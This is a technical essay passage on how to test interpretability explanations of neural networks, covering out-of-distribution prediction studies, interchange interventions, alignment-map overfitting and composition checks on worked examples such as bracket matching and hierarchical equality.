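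Compact proofs have likewise been limited to small networks, such as transformers with one layer and networks with one hidden layer trained on 14,400 possible inputs. Neither approach has yet produced a useful bound or estimate for a full language model from an explanation of how the model works. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

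## Predicting behaviour on inputs the explanation was not fitted to

Proofs have only worked on small networks so far, but anyone can test an explanation by prediction on a network of any size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the explanation and make no further changes to it.
2. Find new inputs on which a catalogue and an algorithm would give different answers.
3. Write down what each of them predicts.
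4. Run the network and compare.

The second step is the hard one. Suppose a program recognizes leap years. One explanation is that it uses a catalogue of 25 endings, and counts a year as a leap year if its last two digits are 00, 04, 08 and so on up to 96. The other is that it uses the Gregorian rule, under which a leap year must be divisible by 4, and by 400 if it ends a century. The two explanations agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, so if we fit both on half of those years and test them on the other half, both get a perfect score. They disagree on 2100, which is a leap year under the catalogue but not under the rule.

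A held-out sample, meaning examples set aside before fitting, comes from the same source as the rest of the data, so it shares whatever coincidence made both explanations fit. Sampling more widely can still miss the inputs on which the explanations disagree. They disagree on only three years in every 400, so a random sample of 100 years would contain none of those years 47% of the time. It is better to look for such inputs deliberately. An unfamiliar input will not necessarily reveal a disagreement; the XOR lookup table, for example, agreed with its network on many unfamiliar inputs.

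A plain list is easier to detect because it predicts nothing for new inputs. The addition network eventually answered the pairs held back from training, none of which appear in a list of the training pairs. A fair test therefore also has to specify how to extend the list, for example by using the nearest entry.

### Simplified transformers and deeper brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that an explanation can fit familiar inputs and fail on new ones. They trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket and at most ten open at once. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by looking for a matching depth, which is the number of brackets open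 at a position.

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for each position it can attend to, the key. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to simplify these lists of 32 numbers in two ways. One kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most. The other sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster. Clustering turns the head into a small catalogue, in which queries from one cluster attend to keys from another. A third simplification, which needed no data, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several.

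They then ran the network with each simplified head and counted how often it gave the same answer as the original. With only four directions, the answers matched almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the simplified network often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original got about 75% right. A version with eight directions failed on some strings that the original got right, particularly at depths 11 and 12.

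The errors indicate that the simplification kept the distinction between odd and even depths but blurred finer ones. One of the strongest directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even, and when the simplified heads were wrong, they tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one.

The version that gave all the attention to one position had the opposite error. It matched the original on new patterns but got slightly more answers right than the original on deeper strings. If we took it for the network's algorithm, we would predict correct answers where the network fails.

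An ordinary held-out sample would have caught part of the problem here. The strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 symbols, far fewer than typical training strings. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, almost every string had a new pattern, and the results were nearly the same as on their long strings with new patterns. Only the deeper strings were outside the training distribution.

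They also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, and tested simplified versions on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement with the original models was consistently lower on these languages than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy repeated sequences, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

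There was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next. In a task of translating instructions into commands, there was also no visible gap when the test used a familiar verb in new combinations, but longer instructions produced a small one. New inputs expose a simplification only if they depend on something it left out.

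### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to judge whether a string of round brackets is valid, using data that fits two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

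| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| `(()` | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | No, only in the test |

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training). All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kinds. On 1,000 strings of the third kind, 66 networks applied the counting rule every time, and 28 applied the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Many of the others fell in between.

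Another 18 networks, all with one layer, called a new string valid if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the invalid ones. A network can therefore use one method on familiar inputs and another on new ones. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut is left over from early training, because it appeared only in networks trained without weight decay.

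To predict which rule a network would use, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Some heads give every violation more attention than any non-violation, or give every violation less. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. A network that keeps track of violations seems likely to be using the nesting rule.

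This guess was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head applied the nesting rule to most of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that mostly applied the rule had such a head, so checking for one would miss the rest.

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other ways of predicting the rule. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen one that is not nesting, so guessing scores 0.5.

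| Basis for the prediction | Random split of the networks | Networks with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If we have already seen networks with the same number of layers and weight decay, those settings predict a new network's rule better than its attention does. Examining attention helps when the settings are new. But general statistics that involve no notion of nesting, such as how much attention falls on the last part of the string, predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. The predictive success is therefore weak evidence that our interpretation of the heads is right.

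### Turning statements into questions

The second population consists of 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

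Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found one in 59 of the 79 models. Having such a head predicted use of the main-clause rule, as 76% of the models with the head mostly used the rule (precision) and 85% of the models that mostly used the rule had the head (recall).

These numbers imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly used the main-clause rule, so predicting that rule for every model would be right 67% of the time. Predictions based on the heads were right about 72% of the time, only a small improvement. The heads' ranking score of 0.76 on models held out from fitting is clearer evidence that they carry some information about which rule a model uses.

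### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

A head could predict the nesting rule without helping to carry it out. To check this, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on the new strings changed substantially. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24, so the effect of removing a part on familiar inputs reveals little about its role on new ones. One possible reason is that networks contain backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs.

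The direction of the change depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends in a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. The presence of either type predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule. But after the intervention, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less, while those with sign-matching heads followed it more. The sign-matching heads had apparently been interfering with the rule.

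This result applies to heads classified by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, removing attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones, which probably explains some of the difference. This difference weakens the evidence that a pattern seen only on familiar data can both predict a rule and suppress it.

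In the question models, removing the relevant heads changed the use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average. The heads were again predictive, but the models did not depend on them.

### Predicting which answers a language model gets right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicted individual answers, mostly from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It started from algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed and tested on familiar prompts. For example, a prompt might say that Anna and Tom were working at a school and that Tom decided to give a book to someone, and the model should answer "Anna". The algorithm proposed for such prompts has a variable that records whether the unrepeated name came first or second.

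Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed this variable properly on a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and copy the internal value that stands for the variable.
2. Insert that value while the model processes an old prompt that it is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the output is the one the algorithm predicts. If the copied value means "first", the model should now give the first name in the old prompt.
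4. Repeat this with several old prompts and average the results.

If the copied value has the expected effect in many different prompts, the model has probably solved the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is probably right. Copying a value this way is called an interchange intervention, which the next section explains. Value probing takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier to read the variable from the model's activations. If the classifier gives "first" and "second" similar probabilities, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

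Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that ignore the algorithm. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own output. The other is a classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score, AUC-ROC, is the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one.

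The five tasks were choosing the right name, judging whether a price is in a given range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues changed each task's prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate but left the task the same. The table covers seven of these ten changes and the best version of each method.

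| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Output probability | Classifier at end of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese instead of American | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices: another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cities: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Cities: examples all from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
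| Exams: extra option, "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by almost 14% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable, although it uses the same variables.

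Testing only on familiar prompts would have ranked the methods differently. On the original price task, the classifier scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. After the change of currency, the classifier fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The classifier had apparently learned signs of correctness specific to the original prompts.

The advantage also depends on how much the new prompts reduce the model's accuracy. When the examples in the city task came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and output probability and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the accuracy was 72%, and only the score for output probability fell.

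These experiments are a limited test of an explanation, since they predict only whether the model's answer is right, not which wrong answer it will give. They also require a known algorithm, and for exam questions the known part covers only how the model picks an option, not how it does algebra or law. On familiar exam questions, output probability predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

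A high score also does not imply that the network has a general rule for the task. The model has to look up which country a city is in, and the explanation is only that it retrieves the country and then states it. This procedure carries over to new prompts, but the model may have memorized the facts one by one.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who found predictive heads that did not carry out the rule. Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each one follows, and a by-product of learning a rule can be a good sign of that. Huang and colleagues predicted where a single network's method fails, which depends more on the parts that carry out the method.

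### Tests from 2026

A recent test on small language models uses the same design as the bracket-string test, except that the ambiguity is in the data used to fit the explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are zero, then pruned everything not needed for a particular task. The remaining circuits were small and often easy to read. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and checked whether the circuits behave like the full model on new prompts.

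The prompts had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the correct next word is "him", referring to Leo. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. Two circuits fit such prompts perfectly, one that matches the gender of the first name and one that gives the opposite gender to the second name. If both names are male, the first circuit still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

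The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the opposite-gender prompts used to find them. These circuits were small and readable, but many used only the second name and gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, where the full model was usually right.

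Pruning can even produce behaviour that we would not expect from the full model. Drori used pruning to look for circuits that continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for similar performance on ordinary pronouns.

Drori's results concern the pruning method and don't imply that sparse models are hard to explain. Drori also set the removed parts to zero, whereas the original method set them to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects it may have made them less faithful. A change to how the pruned model rescales its activations improved the predictions in a larger model but worsened them in a smaller one. The 100 runs shared the same tuned settings, so they are not fully independent evidence.

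Work on character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more encouraging. Gurnee and colleagues used attention patterns to propose a specific way the model should fail, then constructed a "visual illusion" to test it. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of causal analysis that predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting a failure is a stronger success than predicting more right answers, because someone who knew only that the model usually counts well would not expect the failure.

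*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures how an explanation deteriorates as inputs become less familiar. It fits a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a toy network, then shifts the network's inputs in small steps. Both the reconstruction error and the faithfulness gap grew with the shift. Adapting the explainer to the new inputs kept the faithfulness gap near zero. This is useful for describing the new data, but the improved fit is not a successful prediction, because the explanation changed during the test.

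### What a pass or a failure shows

When an explanation correctly predicts a network's behaviour on new inputs, the result counts against every rival explanation that predicted something else. For example, if a network calls `())(` and hundreds of similar strings invalid, it is not simply counting brackets, because these strings have as many opening brackets as closing ones. If the rivals made the same prediction, the test can't distinguish between them, however many inputs it included.

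An explanation that passes on one kind of new input may still fail on another. The version of the bracket-closing network that gave all its attention to one position matched the original on new patterns but not on deeper strings. Testing several kinds of new input is therefore worthwhile, especially the kind for which someone intends to use the explanation.

A failure shows that the explanation does not cover the new inputs, but there are several possible reasons:

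- The explanation is a catalogue without suitable entries for them. The clustered attention heads may be an example, since the strings used to form the clusters never went deeper than ten.
- The explanation describes a cleaner algorithm than the network's own, as when the simplified network did better than the original on deeper strings.
- The network changes its method. An account of how the 18 one-layer networks handle familiar strings could be entirely correct and still fail on the new ones, where they judge by the first bracket.

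When an explanation fails to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, the pattern of errors can help to show why. A catalogue should fail on cases it doesn't list. If the explanation keeps giving right answers where the network gives wrong ones, it is probably simpler than what the network actually does. If the network's answers on the new inputs follow some other simple rule, the network is probably using a different method there, and the explanation may still hold for familiar inputs.

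### Two ways to multiply

Two networks could multiply by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication. If both always get the right answer, their outputs won't show which method either one uses, whatever inputs we choose. Lange gave this example in disagreeing with the commenter who would judge cross-layer transcoders only by their predictions.

The example is valid, but it requires both networks to be perfect. Suppose each occasionally slips when computing 27 × 14 = 378. Repeated addition that misses one of its 14 steps gives 351, short by 27. The school method with a forgotten carry in 27 × 4 gives 358, short by 20. Someone who knows the method can predict the kind of mistake, so wrong answers can be evidence of steps that can't be inferred from right answers. Because real networks make mistakes, the commenter's standard is more powerful than Lange's example suggests.

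Li and colleagues defend a similar standard on philosophical grounds. They call their aim instrumentalist, after the view that science should predict observations and need not uncover what is really there. They compare it to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation alone, and editing a single gene can mislead them by disturbing other processes.

Their own results pose a difficulty for this position, because general attention statistics predicted a network's rule about as well as the hierarchical heads did. If prediction were all that mattered, a statistical model given 15 such statistics would explain the networks as well as an account of how they track nesting, even though it doesn't describe how a network classifies a string. Such a model is enough to flag networks likely to fail, as Li and colleagues could answer, but that task is forecasting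 and needs no mechanistic explanation.

The steps also matter for a practical reason. Nobody can test every input, so trusting an explanation on untested inputs means assuming that the network will keep working the same way. Successful predictions support this assumption only indirectly. Lange's two multiplying networks would pass every test of their answers, but they would hold different intermediate values, and changing one of those values would affect their outputs differently.

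## Testing whether internal interventions have the predicted effects

Changing a value inside a network tests an explanation's steps directly, because the explanation implies what the output should be after the change. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, treats the network and the proposed algorithm each as a set of variables that influence one another. The algorithm describes the network if changes to corresponding variables have corresponding effects.

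### One exchange, step by step

The standard small example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It asks whether two pairs of items show the same relation. For A A B B the answer is yes, because both pairs are equal. For A B C D it is also yes, because both are unequal, and for A A B C it is no. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

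- L: are the first two items equal?
- R: are the last two items equal?
- Answer: do L and R match?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network for this task. In a slightly adapted version, the items a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1, and the first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b)
- f = ReLU(b − a)
- g = ReLU(c − d)
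- h = ReLU(d − c)

The later layers compute |e + f − g − h| − 0.99(e + f + g + h), and the answer is yes if the result is zero or less. An alignment map specifies which internal states stand for which variables. Here, L is true when e and f are equal, and R is true when g and h are equal.

An interchange intervention replaces a variable's value with the value it has on another input:

1. Run the network on a base input, say 1, 1, 0, 1. The neurons are 0, 0, 0, 1, and the answer is no.
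2. Run it on a source input, say 1, 0, 0, 0. The neurons are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the answer is again no.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite e and f with their values from the source. The neurons are now 1, 0, 0, 1. The formula gives 0 − 1.98, so the answer is yes.
4. Make the same exchange in the algorithm. L becomes false, R stays false, and they match, so the algorithm also answers yes.

Both original runs output "no", so the "yes" can't have been carried over from either. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores 50%.

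This is a stronger test than matching outputs. A table of the 16 inputs and their answers has no L to exchange, so it yields no prediction about step 3. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) found that, on an image task, accuracy on held-out images did not reveal which variables a network relied on. For some networks, the intended explanation mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions.

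However, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that interchange intervention accuracy does not test the inner workings of the proposed algorithm. An algorithm that looks up L in a list of equal pairs therefore scores the same as one that compares the two items. A high score is evidence that the network has a variable that works like L, but not that the network computes it with a general rule.

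### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons store one variable as their sum and another as their difference. Their values are 3 and 1 on the base input (sum 4, difference 2), and 5 and 5 on the source input (sum 10, difference 0). To replace only the first variable with its source value, we must set the neurons to 6 and 4, which makes the sum 10 and keeps the difference at 2. Copying just one neuron from the source would change both variables.

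The general method uses an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. We exchange the coordinates for one variable and then convert everything back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(source))

Distributed alignment search trains φ until the exchanges produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations or similar linear maps, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does for arithmetic in a Llama model. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on hierarchical equality, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation revealed it.

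Training the map creates a new risk, since the training rewards φ for producing the very outputs that the test then counts as successes.

### A map that adds the missing step

A second example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can make a network appear to run an algorithm. The network computes both L and the final answer, which it works out directly from all four items. It stores both and outputs the answer. Suppose it gets the answer from a 16-row table and never compares the last two items by themselves.

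We can still define R as "L matches the stored answer". This gives the correct value of R on every input, and the map from the stored values to L and R is invertible. For the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, the network stores L = true and the answer no, so R is false. If we take L = false from the source and keep R, mapping back changes the stored answer to yes, as the algorithm predicts. Every other exchange works too, so the algorithm scores 100% even though the network looks up its answers and only the map compares L with R.

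If we code true as +1 and false as −1, R is L multiplied by the stored answer. A linear map can't multiply two variables, so restricting φ to linear maps would rule out this trick.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is almost always possible. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions, some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

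- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

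Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. In a small trained network, no two of the 1.28 million inputs they tested produced identical sets of activations.

For a single variable, the proof works roughly as follows:

1. Since no two inputs share the same activations, we can give each input a serial number. We choose φ so that every coordinate, taken alone, contains the whole serial number.
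2. After an exchange, the variable's coordinate contains the source's number and the other coordinates contain the base's. This mixture never occurs when the network runs normally, so we are free to decide which activations φ⁻¹ converts it to.
3. The two serial numbers determine what the algorithm would answer. We pick some unused activations that make the network give that answer, and let φ⁻¹ convert the mixture to those.

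Unused activations never run out, because uncountably many lead to each output and there are only countably many mixtures.

The map therefore contains a table with an entry for every combination of base and source. For addition modulo 59, which has 3,481 input pairs, that is about 12 million entries for one variable. The explanation that a reader sees can still be a three-line algorithm, because the table is hidden in the map. Bushnaq and colleagues' artificial decomposition, by contrast, was openly a lookup table.

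### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, and Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting. They used a reversible neural network as φ to see what happens in practice.

They first tried hierarchical equality, with lists of four numbers as items and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the algorithm with L and R scored substantially lower in the third layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With reversible networks, it scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps still scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

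Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the name-choosing task with Anna, Tom and the book. The algorithm for this task has one variable for the order of the names. Models of every size reached essentially 100% with random weights, although none of them could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly from the start of training onward.

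The method sometimes failed. A repeat of the experiment with five training runs of the largest model found no good map for one run that had learned the task. An algorithm for hierarchical equality that only copies the first item stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. For this algorithm, the reversible network could fit 1,000 training exchanges with over 99% accuracy, but it could fit no more than 55% of 1.28 million.

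This may be because a map that recovers the first item would have to separate activations that are almost identical. By the trained network's third layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same L and R were about 45 times closer together than the closest activations from inputs that differed in L or R. The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" therefore covers more than training can achieve.

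All the high scores come from exchanges held back from training, on which the successful maps should have failed if they had merely memorized their training exchanges. For the language models, the maps succeeded partly because the new sentences contained familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the rotation fairly high.

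The items in the hierarchical equality task were random numbers, so familiar names can't explain the scores there. The map had probably learned to compare the items itself. A random network passes on its input in scrambled form, and a map that is a reversible network can be deeper than the network it is supposed to interpret. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even rotations can partly learn a task, because rotations sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy. Testing on new inputs shows when a map has memorized its training examples, but not when it does the computation in the network's place.

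### Thousands of explanations for one small network

False or competing explanations can arise even without powerful maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an exhaustive search through a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. The search assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, without a learned map.

| Explanations found | Number |
|---|---|
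| Circuits that reproduce the output perfectly | 85 |
| Ways to read the neurons of one circuit as logic gates, on average | 536 |
| Circuits with a reading, in total | 45,543 |
| Placements of two candidate algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy | 159 |

Only the 159 placements in the last row passed interchange interventions. The search covered two of 56 possible algorithms for XOR, and both had perfect placements. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle.

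These totals count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, so there are far fewer distinct algorithms than explanations. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. However, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

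### Restricting the map

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for this restriction because they trained some networks to use a known algorithm. Let P, Q and S each represent whether one pair of items is equal. By the distributive law, "(P and Q) or (Q and S)" gives the same answer as "Q and (P or S)", but the two formulas have different intermediate variables.

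| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Score with a rotation | Score with a reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and S) | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| (P and Q) or (Q and S) | Q and (P or S) | About 75% | Almost 100% |
| Q and (P or S) | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| Q and (P or S) | (P and Q) or (Q and S) | About 65% | About 100% |

The rotation identified the right algorithm both times, while the reversible network barely distinguished between the algorithms. This was an easy case for the rotation, though, because training had forced each variable into its own set of neurons.

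The restriction also excludes anything a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that memorize a sequence by storing each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. They knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false explanations. Its thought experiment concerns an absurd algorithm that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender, so that "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". The experiment takes an ordinary language model and adds one neuron that registers gender but has no outgoing connections.

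With some made-up numbers, say the neuron is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman. Another direction in the model, which really does control the verb, is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Turning these two coordinates by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, apart from a constant factor:

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Source: "The woman" | +2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
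| Base with the source's sum | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |

After the exchange, the number coordinate is +1 and the model outputs "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts. The gender neuron has no effect when the model runs normally, but the rotation has connected it to the verb.

An ordinary output check would expose this algorithm, because without an intervention the model writes "is" after both subjects. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, also found such parasite features in actual experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

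*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter restriction, allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This should prevent a map from amplifying a faint, unused signal. It would not exclude the example above, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

### Controls and charges

In a random-network control, researchers run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and compare the two scores. This requires no assumption about how networks store information. By this standard, the eight-layer map's perfect score on the trained Pythia model provides no evidence, because the map also scored perfectly on the untrained one. The rotation's score provides some evidence, because it rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

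Running the search on the trained network with a wrong algorithm, as in the distributive-law experiment, tests whether the search would accept that algorithm too. Running it on an untrained network can't test this. Both controls are more informative if the test inputs contain names or items that weren't used to fit the map.

Another option is to penalize the map's complexity, for example by adding its description length to that of the explanation. This would quickly rule out the map in the proof, whose table grows with the square of the number of inputs. For learned maps, it is harder to say how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes, the kind of classifier used in value probing, and never settled it.

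A further check is to intervene on the parts that an explanation leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared over 30 measures of validity on ten systems, using agreed explanations and deliberately broken versions of them. Only causal measures reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and only if they included interventions on the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In the hand-built equality network, for instance, an explanation that ignored neuron h would fail this check, because changing h can change the answer.

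Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, includes such interventions and passed every test, sometimes with as few as 30 sampled interventions. But they constructed all the alignment maps by hand. The comparison therefore shows which measures work when the map is correct, but it doesn't test whether they would detect a learned map that itself performs the computation attributed to the network.

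### Requiring the explanation to generalize

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it isn't a serious problem. In their view, a network implements any algorithm that can be aligned with it, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But this is an easy standard to meet, and an algorithm that meets it doesn't necessarily explain the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, and after further training.

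Suppose a network can compare shapes and faces, and we explain this by the algorithm with L and R. If the network can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, it should handle pairs of arrows without learning the task again. It can do so only if the network itself assigns the arrows to the right values of L and R. A map that connects unrelated activations case by case gives us no reason to expect the network to handle arrows.

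Geiger and colleagues add that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layer reversible networks. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but training did find high-scoring maps for the random networks. The requirement to generalize is more convincing than the claim about difficulty. It means repeating the interventions on unfamiliar inputs, because Li and colleagues found that the effect of removing a part on familiar inputs does little to predict its effect on new ones.

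### Doing without a single explanation

We can also stop expecting a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* draws an analogy to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. If two explanations both let us predict and control a network, it may not matter which one we use. We can't rely on simplicity to choose between them, because it didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks.

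This attitude is reasonable when rival explanations differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, but harder to accept when they differ on whether the network follows a procedure at all, as with the equality network that looks up its answers. Sometimes an intervention that needs no alignment map can decide between them. Deleting one row of the 16-row table spoils the answer to one input. Removing neuron h from the hand-built network makes the items 0, 1 look equal, so it spoils the answers to all four inputs ending in that pair.

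## Testing whether explanations combine and carry over to other inputs

Explanations of single inputs add up to an explanation of the network only if they fit together. Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into a test for their parameter components. Suppose the components in a set S₁ reproduce the network's output on input x₁, and those in S₂ reproduce it on x₂. If we keep every component that belongs to either set, the output should still be right on both inputs:

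f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

Here f(x | S) is the output for x when the weights are the sum of the components in S.

### A network with one weight

The network f(x) = 2x has a single weight of 2, and its training inputs are 3 and 5. A catalogue gives each input its own component with a weight of 2. These add up to 4, but the pieces must sum to the network's actual weight of 2, so the catalogue also needs a remainder of −2.

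| Components kept | Total weight | Output for 3 | Output for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one for 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| The one for 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Both | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| The one for 3 and the remainder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
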